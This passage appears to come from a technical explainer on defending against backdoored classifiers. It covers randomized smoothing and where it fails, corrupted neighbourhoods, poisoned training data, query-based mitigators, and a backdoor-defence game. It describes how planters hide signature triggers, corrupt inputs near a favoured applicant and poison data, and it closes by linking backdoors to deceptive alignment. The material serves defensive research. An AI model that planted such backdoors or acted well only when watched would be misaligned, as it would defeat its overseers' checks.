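The bank needs about 1,060 queries to be within 0.1 with 99% confidence, and about 106,000 to be within 0.01. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the input or the model, so Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as constant.

The bank must draw new noise after it receives the application, because the formula applies to an input chosen without knowledge of the noise. If Snoogle knew the noise vectors in advance, it could look for an edit that works on those particular copies. The bank should also add the sampling error to the theorem's bound. If each of two estimates may be off by up to 0.01, their difference may be off by up to 0.02.

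Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies. A prediction without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, that radius is at most about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. An attacker who cannot change the answer may still be able to bring the vote close to a tie, in which case the procedure often returns no answer. Brau and colleagues say the method's two main practical drawbacks are the computation it requires and a guarantee that is only probabilistic.

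### Why the average error grows slowly

The second inequality says that the score of a noisy copy, h(x + t), differs from the correct value f(x) by at most the model's error at x + t plus the change in f between x and x + t.

1. Adding the same t to every input shifts the whole uniform population without making it denser anywhere. On average, noisy copies therefore meet the model's mistakes no more often than ordinary inputs do, and the first part contributes at most err(h).
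2. The noise vector has an average length of at most σ√d. The ground truth changes by at most L per unit of length, so the second part contributes at most Lσ√d.

Goldwasser and colleagues count the second part twice to deal with the edge of U, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. Counting it once is enough, because err(H) averages only over inputs inside U.

The first step fails if the inputs are not uniform. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, so their noisy copies fall outside that part. A planter's model could be accurate on every real photograph and give arbitrary answers on the noisy copies. The bank would notice this if it tested H, but not if it tested only h.

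The proof also needs a condition at the edge of U that the theorem doesn't state. It sets both h and f to zero outside U, and it then uses the Lipschitz bound for f across the edge, so f has to fade to zero there. Suppose instead that h and f both equal 1 throughout a high-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Then L = 0 inside the cube and the model makes no errors, so the theorem seems to promise that smoothing adds none. With σ = 5, however, almost every noisy copy leaves the cube, the smoothed score is close to 0, and the error is close to 1. (For the same reason, the first inequality applies only to pairs of inputs inside U if one also sets H to zero outside.)

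A client can avoid the artificial zeros by letting the model answer outside U, or by moving out-of-range values back to the nearest permitted value. The first inequality still holds after either change, because it holds for any function with scores in the right range. The client then has to test whether the second holds. Goldwasser and colleagues present the theorem as an example of what can be proved under various smoothness conditions.

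The second inequality is also weaker than the first because it only limits the average error. If err(H) is 0.15, at most 15% of inputs can have an error of 1 or more, the minimum needed to turn a clear refusal (f = −1) into an approval. The theorem doesn't determine which inputs those are, so the planter may be able to choose them. The first inequality holds for every pair of inputs, but like any certificate of robustness, it doesn't guarantee that a score is correct.

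### A worked example

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model whose average error is at most ε and a ground truth with L = 1/d^(3/4). They set σ = εd^(1/4). For d = 100,000,000 and ε = 0.05, this gives L = 0.000001 and σ = 5. The average error of the smoothed model is then at most

0.05 + 2 · 0.000001 · 5 · 10,000 = 0.15.

Counting the change in f only once would lower this to 0.10.

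The smoothed score changes by at most 1/4 within a radius of 1/4 divided by the Lipschitz constant. This radius is about 0.33 with the theorem's constant and about 1.6 with the smaller constant. If the bank approves only applications with a smoothed score above 1/4, no change within this radius can get an application approved if its score was below zero.

The theorem guarantees a small added error only if the ground truth f is very smooth. The noise vector has a length of about 50,000, and f must hardly change over that distance, although the protected radius is just 1.6. The gap between the two lengths comes from the factor √d, which reflects the worst case. If f is linear, the noise cancels out on average and smoothing leaves f unchanged, apart from effects at the edge of U.

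If inputs are strings of 100,000,000 zeros and ones, any two are at most 10,000 apart, so with this L the ground truth f can vary by no more than 0.01 over all inputs. A model that always gave the same score would do almost as well, so the example shows very little. Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a ground truth that doesn't change drastically when fewer than d^(3/4) digits flip, which here is a million. That description fits if L limits the change per flipped digit, but the theorem uses Euclidean distance, so a million flips change f by at most 0.001. For f to reach both −1 and +1, some inputs must be at least two million apart, which requires at least one coordinate to span a range of 200 or more.

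They add that one can prove similar theorems for strings of digits, using noise that flips digits at random and measuring distance by the number of flips. The difficulty there is different, because such a theorem would have to cover every model, including one that outputs only the first digit, as −1 or +1. If the noise flips each digit with probability q < 1/2, changing that digit moves the smoothed score by 2(1 − 2q). To keep this below 1/4, q must exceed 43.75%, and noise that strong destroys most of the information in the input. The error is then guaranteed to stay small only if the ground truth barely depends on the input.

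### Signature triggers inside and outside the radius

With a 2048-bit signature, the trigger can have a length of √2049, or about 45, far beyond the radius of 1.6. At this distance and with σ = 5, the first inequality allows the scores to change by almost 2, nearly their whole range. To bring the trigger inside the radius, the bank would have to raise σ to about 145. The theorem's limit on the added error would then be 2.9, which rules nothing out because two scores between −1 and +1 can never differ by more than 2.

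Noise may disable this backdoor anyway, because one wrong bit makes a signature invalid. If the network rounds each noisy number to 0 or 1, then with σ = 5 it gets 46% of the bits wrong. The chance that all 2,048 bits of the signature survive in a given copy is then about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸.

Much weaker noise would be enough, because the signature also depends on the rest of the input. With σ = 0.1, the network misreads each digit with a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so it gets about 29 of 100,000,000 digits wrong. Nearly every copy then fails the check and gets its ordinary answer, so the smoothed model behaves as if it had no backdoor. The theorem guarantees a radius of only 0.03 at this noise level, but the noise removes a trigger more than a thousand times as long.

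The bank cannot count on this, because it depends on the fragility of one design, and a planter who expects noise can choose a sturdier one. The first inequality covers every design, but only for short triggers. The signature described earlier, hidden in the last binary digits of 513 colour values, is at most 0.09 long. With σ = 0.25, one of the noise levels that Cohen and colleagues used on ImageNet, a trigger of that length can move the smoothed score by at most about 0.28.

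## Where noise fails

To know whether a noise level σ is large enough, the bank needs an upper limit on the length of Snoogle's triggers. By the overlap argument, a trigger must be at least 1.35σ long to move a smoothed score by 1, half the full range. If the bank knows that no trigger is longer than 0.1, it can set σ = 1, and then no trigger moves a smoothed score by more than 0.08.

### The contest over σ

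Goldwasser and colleagues describe the choice of σ as a "back-and-forth clash" between planter and client. If the bank knows how long the triggers are, it can raise σ well above that length. If Snoogle knows σ, it can plan for larger changes, provided nobody notices them. The 2022 paper also states that a planter can make triggers that tolerate noise, as long as σ is much smaller than the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore advise caution and write that the method "does not provide absolute immunity".

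Keeping σ secret would probably help the bank only a little. Snoogle trained the model, so it can measure how accuracy falls as the noise grows and estimate the highest level the bank could tolerate.

The 2022 paper's answer is that σ sets a threshold, and that a client should be able to detect larger changes by other means. This is plausible for a loan application if a large change means an obviously false income. It is less convincing for pictures, because Euclidean length is a poor measure of how visible a change is. In a colour picture of 400 by 400 pixels, turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1.7. Changing all 480,000 colour values by 1/255, the smallest possible step, is a change of length 2.7, although hardly anyone would see it.

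The same issue arises with backdoors for obfuscated networks. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues concede that noise could disrupt their triggers, which sit in the least significant digits of the input. They expect modified attacks to get past such a fix, and compare this to the long history of attacks and defences in cryptography, but do not construct such an attack. Measurements would help, but the experiments in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* did not include smoothing, so they do not show how often the real key would still flip an answer under noise.

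### The cost of strong noise

The bank cannot simply raise σ until every plausible trigger falls within the protected radius, because noise also makes the model less accurate on clean inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that neutralising some backdoors may require so much noise that the model becomes useless on those inputs.

An honest random-feature network shows how quickly this can happen. If one of its cosine waves has the random weight vector g, averaging over the noise t gives

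average of cos(2π(⟨g, x + t⟩ + b)) = exp(−2π²σ²‖g‖²) · cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Smoothing therefore keeps every wave but makes it smaller. Since ‖g‖² is close to d, the factor for d = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.001 is about exp(−2π²), or three billionths, the same as for the random steps of length 1 considered earlier. The noise changes each coordinate by only about a thousandth, but with a million coordinates its total length is about 1.

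To keep half the signal, the bank could use a σ of at most 0.00019. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, the trigger had a length of 20, so by the overlap argument σ must be about 15 to limit the trigger's effect on the score to 1. That is almost 80,000 times as much noise as the honest network can tolerate.

Multiplying the smoothed score by 370 million would restore its original size but also magnify the sampling error and the effect of any trigger. For an input whose original score was 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ queries to get even the sign right with 99% confidence. If the model returns only labels, the formula does not apply exactly. But a mean noisy score so close to zero implies that positive and negative scores nearly cancel, so the labels of the noisy copies are weak evidence of the original's label.

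The 2022 theorem is consistent with this collapse. Its limit on the added error is 2Lσ√d, which equals 2L here. A ground truth that changes from −1 to +1 within a distance of 1 has an L of at least 2, so the limit is at least 4 and doesn't exclude any possible error.

The example also depends on the paper's scaling. If the weights were 1,000 times smaller, the same noise would leave 99.998% of the signal. But the waves and the trigger would also be 1,000 times longer, so the ratio between the noise the bank needs and the noise it can tolerate would not change.

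Other networks tolerate noise better, especially if they were trained on noisy pictures, as in Cohen and colleagues' work. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes an alternative for classifiers trained in the ordinary way, Salman and colleagues' denoised smoothing. The client puts a second network, the denoiser, in front of the classifier to turn each noisy copy back into something like a clean picture, then averages the classifier's answers as before.

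A bank that cannot retrain Snoogle's model can put a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser and the classifier together form a function with scores between −1 and +1, so the first inequality of the 2022 theorem holds for the pair, even if both were built maliciously. Only the accuracy depends on how well the denoiser works, and the bank can test that. A denoiser needs inputs with some regularity, such as the smooth surfaces in photographs. If all combinations of coordinates were equally likely, it could not separate the noise from the input.

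### Corrupted neighbourhoods

Smoothing can also fail at a noise level that leaves the model accurate. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues write that smoothing "is not an effective defense against malicious backdoors" because, as explained earlier, a planter can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input. Two of the four authors, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

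In one example, a tax authority hires a company called Eve to build a model that spots fraudulent returns. Eve adds a secret whitelist of people whose returns always pass and a secret blacklist of people whose returns usually go to an auditor. The attack works without anyone editing a return, so there is no trigger for the noise to destroy.

A calculation for the loan example shows how little accuracy such a list costs. Suppose that an application consists of 30 numbers between 0 and 1, that all combinations are equally likely, and that the bank uses σ = 0.1. Snoogle wants to favour one applicant, whose numbers are all near the middle of the range. It delivers a model that answers +1 everywhere within a distance of 0.7 of that application. About 98% of the noisy copies fall inside this ball, so the smoothed score is at least about 0.97, whatever the applicant deserves. The ball fills only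 about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the space of applications. The model's average error therefore rises by at most 10⁻⁹, and the bank would have to test about two billion random applications to expect a single one inside the ball. (Real applications cluster, so a ball around a typical one would contain more of them and would be easier to notice.)

This is consistent with the 2022 theorem, which limits only the average error, and that average has hardly changed. The smoothness that the theorem guarantees even spreads the mistake, so every application within about 0.2 of the favoured applicant's also gets a positive smoothed score.

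A certificate would not reveal the problem either. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the certified radius depends only on the winning class's share of the vote and the kind of change the client wants to exclude, so a corrupted neighbourhood with a 98% vote gets the same radius as an uncorrupted one with the same vote.

The 2024 criticism is right about inputs that the planter chose in advance, but not about all backdoors. It disputes the assumption that the model is mostly right near the input. Guarantees like that of Cohen and colleagues rely on this assumption, but the first inequality of the 2022 theorem does not. If Snoogle sells edits to whoever asks, and the edits are short compared with σ, smoothing prevents them from changing anyone's score by much. The inequality does not protect against the backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues, which make distant inputs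 look alike. The defences proposed in the 2024 paper avoid corrupted neighbourhoods by querying the model at random inputs instead of nearby ones.

### From scores to decisions

Even when the smoothed scores are accurate, the bank has to approve or refuse each application by comparing its score with a threshold. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the certified radius as the margin, the distance of the score from the threshold, divided by the Lipschitz constant. With a threshold of zero and a constant of 0.80/σ, an application with a smoothed score of 0.05 has a radius of only about 0.06σ. The radius shrinks to zero as the score approaches the threshold.

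Many inputs can lie this close to the boundary. One example is the majority rule on random strings of d zeros and ones, where a change can alter each digit by a fraction. The signed Euclidean distance from a string to the boundary is the number of ones minus d/2, divided by √d. The number of ones has a standard deviation of √d/2, so the distance has a standard deviation of 1/2 for every d. Half of all strings therefore lie within about 0.34 of the boundary, although two random strings of 10,000 digits are about 71 apart. Smoothing does not move the boundary of a linear rule, so more noise does not help these strings.

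With more than two classes, the radius depends on the two leading classes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives it as

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. At σ = 0.5, shares of 40% and 38% give a radius of 0.013. A common simplification replaces p₂ by 1 − p₁, its largest possible value, which turns the formula into the two-class one. This loses some certificates entirely. With shares of 45% and 10%, the full formula gives 0.29, but the simplified one gives no radius, because the winner has less than half the vote.

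The bank can protect decisions near the threshold by sending them to a loan officer. If it approves scores above 0.25, refuses those below −0.25 and sends the rest to the officer, a refused applicant needs a change of at least 0.64σ to gain automatic approval. More noise increases this protected distance, but it also increases the officer's workload. On the majority rule, σ = 0.25 gives a protected distance of 0.16 and sends about 13% of random strings to the officer, while σ = 1 gives a distance of 0.64 and sends about 48%. A tiny change can still move an application from refusal to review, or from review to approval.

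*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* gives a larger radius when the original classifier has a known Lipschitz constant. The gain can be small near the boundary. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, and σ and the original constant are both 1, the steepest possible slope of the smoothed output at the boundary falls from 0.399 to 0.383, so the radius there grows by about 4%. The gain is larger when the constant is smaller, but such a network is already fairly robust without noise. A planter's model may have no finite constant, in which case there is no gain.

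### Distances other than Euclidean length

Gaussian noise suits Euclidean distance because it spreads equally in all directions. A client may instead want to limit the change to each coordinate. If each of d coordinates can change by up to ε, the Euclidean length of the whole change can reach ε√d, so the certified radius must be at least that large. A better proof cannot remove the factor √d for Gaussian noise, because in the worst case the classifier has a flat boundary and the small changes in all the coordinates push the input straight towards it.

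*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that certified radii can be smaller than an attacker's change even with only a few features. The method adds noise to a selected group of numbers that describe network traffic, and its guarantee covers only changes within that group. An attacker who can change each of roughly 14 to 27 features by 0.05 can produce a Euclidean change of about 0.19 to 0.26. The paper's certified radii of 0.05 and 0.15 do not fully cover this.

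The problem is much worse for pictures. A change of 1/255 in each of 480,000 colour values has a length of 2.7, so the bank would need σ = 2 to keep such a change from moving a smoothed score by more than 1. The colour values run only from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would hide most of the picture.

Other noise distributions do not avoid this problem. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise protecting every possible classifier against changes of ε per coordinate must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε√d in nearly all coordinates. A client who knows more about a particular network might do better, because the result applies only to guarantees that hold for all classifiers, but a client with an untrusted model needs such a guarantee.

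When a change is measured by the number of coordinates it alters, a single coordinate can change by any amount unless the client restricts its range. Without that restriction, no fixed σ is enough. With values between 0 and 1, changing k coordinates moves the input a Euclidean distance of at most √k, but for a signature trigger this bound is still far larger than the usual radii.

When the inputs are strings of digits and the noise flips digits at random, protecting every model against a one-digit change already takes strong noise, as shown earlier, and longer triggers require more. To keep a trigger of 513 flips from moving the smoothed score by more than 1, the noise must flip each digit with a probability of about 48.5%, and 50% would erase the input completely. At 48.5%, a string of 10,000 digits with 5,050 ones would have a smoothed score of about 0.02 under the majority rule, down from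 +1 without noise.

### Poisoned training data

In many attacks, the attacker corrupts some of the data that an honest trainer uses but never touches the model. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) showed that such an attacker can target every class at once. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, corrupting 2,000 pictures, or 0.16% of the data, steered test pictures into a chosen class 80% of the time. With 5,000 corrupted pictures, the rate was 95.5%. In a larger collection with 6,000 classes, corrupting 0.15% of the data gave a rate of 47%.

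In tests, none of four defences that try to remove the backdoor by retraining or pruning the network lowered the attacker's success rate by more than ten points. Each was allowed to reduce ordinary accuracy by at most two percentage points. Removing the backdoor completely by further training required about 40% of the original data in clean form.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* cites work by Schneider and colleagues as evidence that poisoned data can defeat smoothing, but they did not test smoothing. They argue briefly that defences against adversarial examples are ineffective here because poisoned triggers are not adversarial perturbations. That reason is insufficient because the first inequality of the 2022 theorem holds for every model and every short change, however the model's mistakes arose. Their more successful trigger falls outside the theorem because it is too long. It is a black-and-white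 patch covering 3.8% of the picture, or about 5,800 colour values. On a mid-grey background, its Euclidean length is about 38, and limiting its effect on a smoothed score to 1 would require σ = 28. Experiments would be needed to show whether weaker noise disables the patch in practice.

A client who controls the training can also add noise there. *RAB* (2020) treats training and prediction as a single procedure that takes a training set and an input and returns a label. It adds noise to both, and ordinary smoothing is the special case without noise in the training set. The same kind of radius applies to the changes in the poisoned examples and the triggered input together. If the Gaussian noise has the same level throughout, the size of the combined change is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. If 100 poisoned pictures and one triggered input were all changed by the same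 amount, a radius of 1 would cover them only if that amount was less than 0.1. Altered labels would need separate treatment.

Recent work extends this approach to other kinds of randomness. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) combines steps such as training on random subsets, adding noise to the inputs and flipping labels, and computes a single certificate for attacks on the training examples, their labels and the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives joint guarantees for two existing training methods when the client also smooths the predictions, and tests them on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST and on CIFAR-10. For language models, *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds noise during fine-tuning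 and at prediction. Its guarantee, too, holds only for changes below a certain radius and with a chosen level of confidence.

All these methods require an honest trainer who adds the noise as agreed. A bank can use them if it trains its own model on data it has collected from doubtful sources. If Snoogle does the training, it can leave out the noise or build the backdoor in afterwards.

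## Defences that need neither noise nor detection

With smoothing, the bank queries Snoogle's model close to the application it wants to score, where Snoogle may have prepared the answers. If the correct scores follow a known kind of rule, the bank can instead query the model at random points across the input space and work out the score from the answers. This technique, called random self-reduction, dates back to 1980s research on correcting faulty programs.

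### Repairing a faulty addition program

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which appeared at the STOC conference in 2025, Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. P gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and makes three calls:

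1. Use P to compute x + u.
2. Use P to compute y − u.
3. Use P to add the two results.

The u cancels, so the result is x + y if all three calls were correct. At least one of them fails about 39% of the time, which is worse than a single direct call. But a direct call on a bad input gives the same wrong answer every time, while the three calls can give the right answer when repeated with a new u. The user therefore repeats them with many values of u and takes the majority answer, without learning which inputs are bad. After 101 rounds the majority is wrong with a probability of about 1%, and after 1,000 rounds with a probability below 10⁻¹¹.

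The example depends on the errors being scattered at random. A planter could instead corrupt every call whose first number is x, which spoils the first step for every u but affects only one input in n. To guard against a planter, the client has to choose queries so that each one, taken by itself, is distributed like an ordinary input. A model that is accurate on average is then probably accurate on each query, whichever input the client wants to know about.

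### A definition of secure mitigation

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor very broadly in the 2024 paper. Many different models have an error of at most ε₀, and a planter picks one of them with malicious intent. A mitigator is an efficient procedure that can query the delivered model and draw labelled examples. It is secure if it meets two conditions for every model with an error of at most ε₀:

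- Its output has an error of at most ε₁.
- Its output has almost the same probability distribution as a model from a clean reference distribution, which the client fixes without regard to the delivered model.

The reference could be the distribution of models that the client would get by training honestly. The strictest version of the definition requires the probability of any event to differ by at most a negligible amount between the distribution of cleaned models and the reference. The same reference applies to all sufficiently accurate models, so Snoogle's choice of which one to deliver has practically no effect on the cleaned model. The cleaned model may still be wrong about some applicants, but Snoogle cannot choose which ones.

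A client could meet this definition by discarding the model and training a new one, so mitigation is useful only if it takes fewer resources than that. A global mitigator returns a complete clean model, while a local mitigator returns only the answer for one input, which can take far fewer resources.

One requirement is that the delivered model is accurate, which the client can check on labelled examples. The other is that the ground truth belongs to a suitable family. The paper treats this as a security assumption, in which the planter controls the model but not the task. All three of its main results also assume uniformly distributed inputs.

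### Ground truths with few strong terms

One result covers inputs that are lists of n values, each +1 or −1. Every function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of coordinates. The majority of three values, for instance, equals

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

These are the function's Fourier weights. A function is τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size, so the majority of three is ½-heavy.

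If both the delivered model and some τ-heavy function h have an average squared error of at most τ²/36 on the true labels, then each of the model's weights is within τ/3 of the corresponding weight of h. The terms that appear in h therefore have weights of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and all others have at most τ/3. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm finds the large terms by querying the model, so with overwhelming probability it returns exactly the terms of h. The mitigator then discards the model and estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples. The planter could have influenced the result only through the list of terms, which is the same for every sufficiently accurate model. This global mitigator meets the strictest version of the definition.

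Mitigation can take far less computation than learning the function from scratch. For decision trees that make at most ten yes/no tests on an input with 1,024 coordinates, a standard method for learning from random examples takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, which is 2¹⁰⁰ here, while the mitigator runs in polynomial time. But τ is then 1/512, and for yes/no labels the theorem applies only if the model errs on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or one in 38 million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the client would need to test the model on about 113 million labelled inputs and find no errors.

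### Linear ground truths and two correlated points

For real-valued scores, Goldwasser and colleagues give a local mitigator that needs no labelled examples. It assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region in n dimensions. It also assumes that, on at least 99% of inputs, the true score is within δ/(20n) of some linear function h and the model's score is within δ/(20n) of the true score. Under these assumptions, for any application x*, including one the planter singled out, the mitigator returns a score within δ of h(x*), except with negligible probability.

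Copying the addition example would mean querying the model at a random point u and at x* − u, then adding the replies. But the second point depends on x*, so the planter could have corrupted the places where it is likely to fall, and it may lie outside the region altogether. The mitigator instead does the following:

1. Draw a random point x from the region.
2. Draw the line segment from x* through x to the edge of the region, and call its length t.
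3. Choose a second point x′ on this segment, at distance t · V^(1/n) from x*, where V is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Query the model at x and x′ and extend the straight line through the two replies back to x*.
5. Repeat with new points and take the median of the results.

If the two points lie at distances r and r′ from x* and the replies are y and y′, the fourth step gives

(r′y − ry′) / (r′ − r).

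The exponent 1/n in the third step makes x′ uniformly distributed over the region, like x. Choosing x′ uniformly along the segment would not do this. If x* were the centre of a ball, for example, half of the points chosen that way would lie within half the radius, which contains only 2⁻ⁿ of the volume. The two points depend on each other and on x*, but each alone is an ordinary random input, so the planter cannot prepare for it. The mitigator discards pairs that lie too close together, because they magnify errors too much. The proof shows that at most 32% of the remaining pairs include a bad reply, so bad replies cannot corrupt the median.

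For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the model must be accurate to within 0.1/20,000 = 0.000005 on at least 99% of inputs. The requirement is so strict because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near the far end of these segments, so x and x′ are typically only about 0.07% of the segment apart. The mitigator has to extend the line over the remaining distance to x*. If the model is 0.000005 too high at one point and equally too low at the other, the result at x* is off by about 0.014. At the smallest gap the mitigator accepts, about 0.025% of the segment, the same errors shift it by 0.04. The true scores may also deviate from the linear function, which can double this to 0.08, still within the guaranteed 0.1.

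In the loan example with 30 numbers, smoothing failed because Snoogle had corrupted a ball around a favoured applicant. The ball is so small that the chance of any of 3,200 random queries landing in it is below two in a million. If the correct scores are linear and the model is accurate to 0.00017 outside the ball, the mitigator gives the bank a score within 0.1 of the right one. However, a bank that knew its scores were linear could fit the 31 coefficients itself from a few dozen accurately labelled applications. The mitigator becomes attractive when n is large and labels are expensive, because its number of queries does not grow with n, while training from scratch needs a number of examples proportional to n.

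The planter also keeps some control, because small systematic errors in the model can move the result anywhere within h(x*) ± δ. Goldwasser and colleagues remove this bias under the further assumption that the noise in the true labels is harmless and independent of the inputs. They show that a planter can shift the result systematically only through errors that grow or shrink linearly with the distance from x*, which add a constant to the result. The improved mitigator estimates this constant by comparing the model with true labels on random examples, then subtracts it. The planter can still make the answers vary more, but their average is h(x*). The improved mitigator also magnifies errors less, by about n^0.9 instead of n. For n = 1,000, that is about 500 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

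The improved mitigator splits the corrected results into batches, takes the median of each batch and averages the medians. The more usual method, taking the median of the batch averages, fails if a third of the results can be arbitrarily wrong. Even with only two results per batch, 5/9 of the batches would contain a wrong result, and a single huge value can make a batch's average far too large.

### Polynomial ground truths

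The same approach works if the ground truth is close to a polynomial of degree d. The mitigator draws d + 1 random points on a line through x*, fits a polynomial in one variable to the model's outputs at those points, and evaluates it at x*. The number of queries is proportional to d and does not depend on n, while the number of examples needed to train from scratch grows like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to d.

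This defence also reduces accuracy. The constants in the proof allow the final error to be 4 · (80nd²)^d times the model's own. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, that factor is about 4 × 10¹¹, so a final error of 0.1 requires a model accurate to about 2 × 10⁻¹³ on at least 97.5% of inputs. Ordinary 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, cannot represent scores that precisely.

Some loss of this kind is inevitable. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two possible ground truths on the unit ball, one that is zero everywhere and one that equals (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2). These differ by 1 at the centre, but for n = 1,000 dimensions and d = 4, they differ by 0.001 or more on fewer than one input in seven million, because almost all of the ball's volume is near its surface. A model that always returns zero is therefore accurate under both ground truths, and querying it cannot reveal whether the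 correct score at the centre is 0 or 1.

### Why mitigation needs an assumption about the task

Random self-reduction works because the correct answers at some inputs determine the correct answers at others. Suppose every label were instead an independent coin flip. The model's answers at other inputs would then contain no information about the correct label at x*. The client could query the model at x*, but the planter may have corrupted that answer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in this case a mitigator that uses k labelled examples and q queries has no real advantage over a learner that ignores the model and draws about 2(k + q) labelled examples.

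A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman extends the limit to any method that has to work for every distribution of inputs. If a client receives a perfectly honest model, querying it is as good as querying the ground truth. But a learner without a model can imitate this client by drawing a large labelled sample, treating it as the whole population, and answering every query from it. Queries to the model therefore save little unless the client knows something about the task. The argument doesn't apply to methods designed for uniform inputs, because the imitation replaces the real distribution with a finite list of points.

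The paper leaves open whether broader families of ground truths that are common in real data allow random self-reduction. Its mitigators only query the model, so it also leaves open whether a client could do better by using the model's weights.

### A game in which the defender sees the suspect input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender the complete model and the particular input that may set off the backdoor. The defender does not have to judge the model in isolation, which the 2022 paper had shown to be impossible in some cases. The game has four steps:

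1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of yes/no functions.
2. Chance draws a target input x* from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

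The attacker must not know x* when choosing f. Otherwise the attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 only at x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only at some other random point. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a single point, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

The two 2024 papers therefore restrict the attacker in opposite ways. In the work on mitigation, the planter can choose the input but not the task, whereas in the game the attacker chooses the task and the input is random. A guarantee from the game would not cover an applicant whom Snoogle selected in advance for secret approval.

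### Which functions a defender can protect

If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, D, which is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every combination of labels. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can almost always win when ε is much smaller than 1/D, but not otherwise. The limit arises because an attacker can spread the distribution evenly over D such inputs. Changing one label then affects only 1/D of the distribution, and the defender cannot recognise the change because every combination of labels matches some function in the class.

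In the winning defence, the defender draws a sample of inputs, labels them with the delivered function, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the label of the suspect input from that sample alone. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and flags the input if most of the predictions differ from the delivered function's output. With about 1/(5ε) inputs per sample, at least four out of five samples contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the backdoor rarely affects the prediction. For D = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each sample has 200,000 inputs and the defender errs about 0.15% of the time.

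The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. But if a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable for small enough ε. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least in an idealised setting where all parties can query a common random function.

A defender can also win without learning anything when the functions are decision trees and the inputs are uniformly random strings of zeros and ones. The defender follows the tree once and raises the alarm if the path is unusually long. Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and ε is 10⁻¹⁸, or about 2⁻⁶⁰. A share of 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs follows any given path of k questions. If x* followed short paths in both f and f*, the share of inputs that follow the same two paths, and so get the same changed label, would exceed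 ε. At least one of the paths must therefore have 30 or more questions. A random input follows such a long path in f with a probability of at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million, so the long path is almost certainly in f*. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it examines how the function arrived at its answer, as this one does.

### Where obfuscation blocks the defence

For circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without its key. The key in this construction can be punctured at x*, which leaves a key that works for every input except x*. The proof compares three programs, all of them obfuscated:

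1. The original f computes the pseudorandom function with the full key.
2. An intermediate program uses the punctured key and has the correct label for x* written into it. It gives the same answers as f on every input, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
3. The backdoored f* also uses the punctured key, but has the wrong label for x* written into it.

To tell the second program from the third, the defender would need to know the correct label of x*. Without the full key, this label looks like a random bit, even to someone who has the punctured key. The defender therefore cannot tell f from f*, even when given x*, the only input on which they differ. It is an open question whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

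### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors because they resemble deceptive alignment, a scenario in which a highly capable model learns to behave well only when it picks up subtle signs of being in training. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input, rare in training, on which f* misbehaves. Giving the defender the suspect input is reasonable because developers can monitor a system while it runs.

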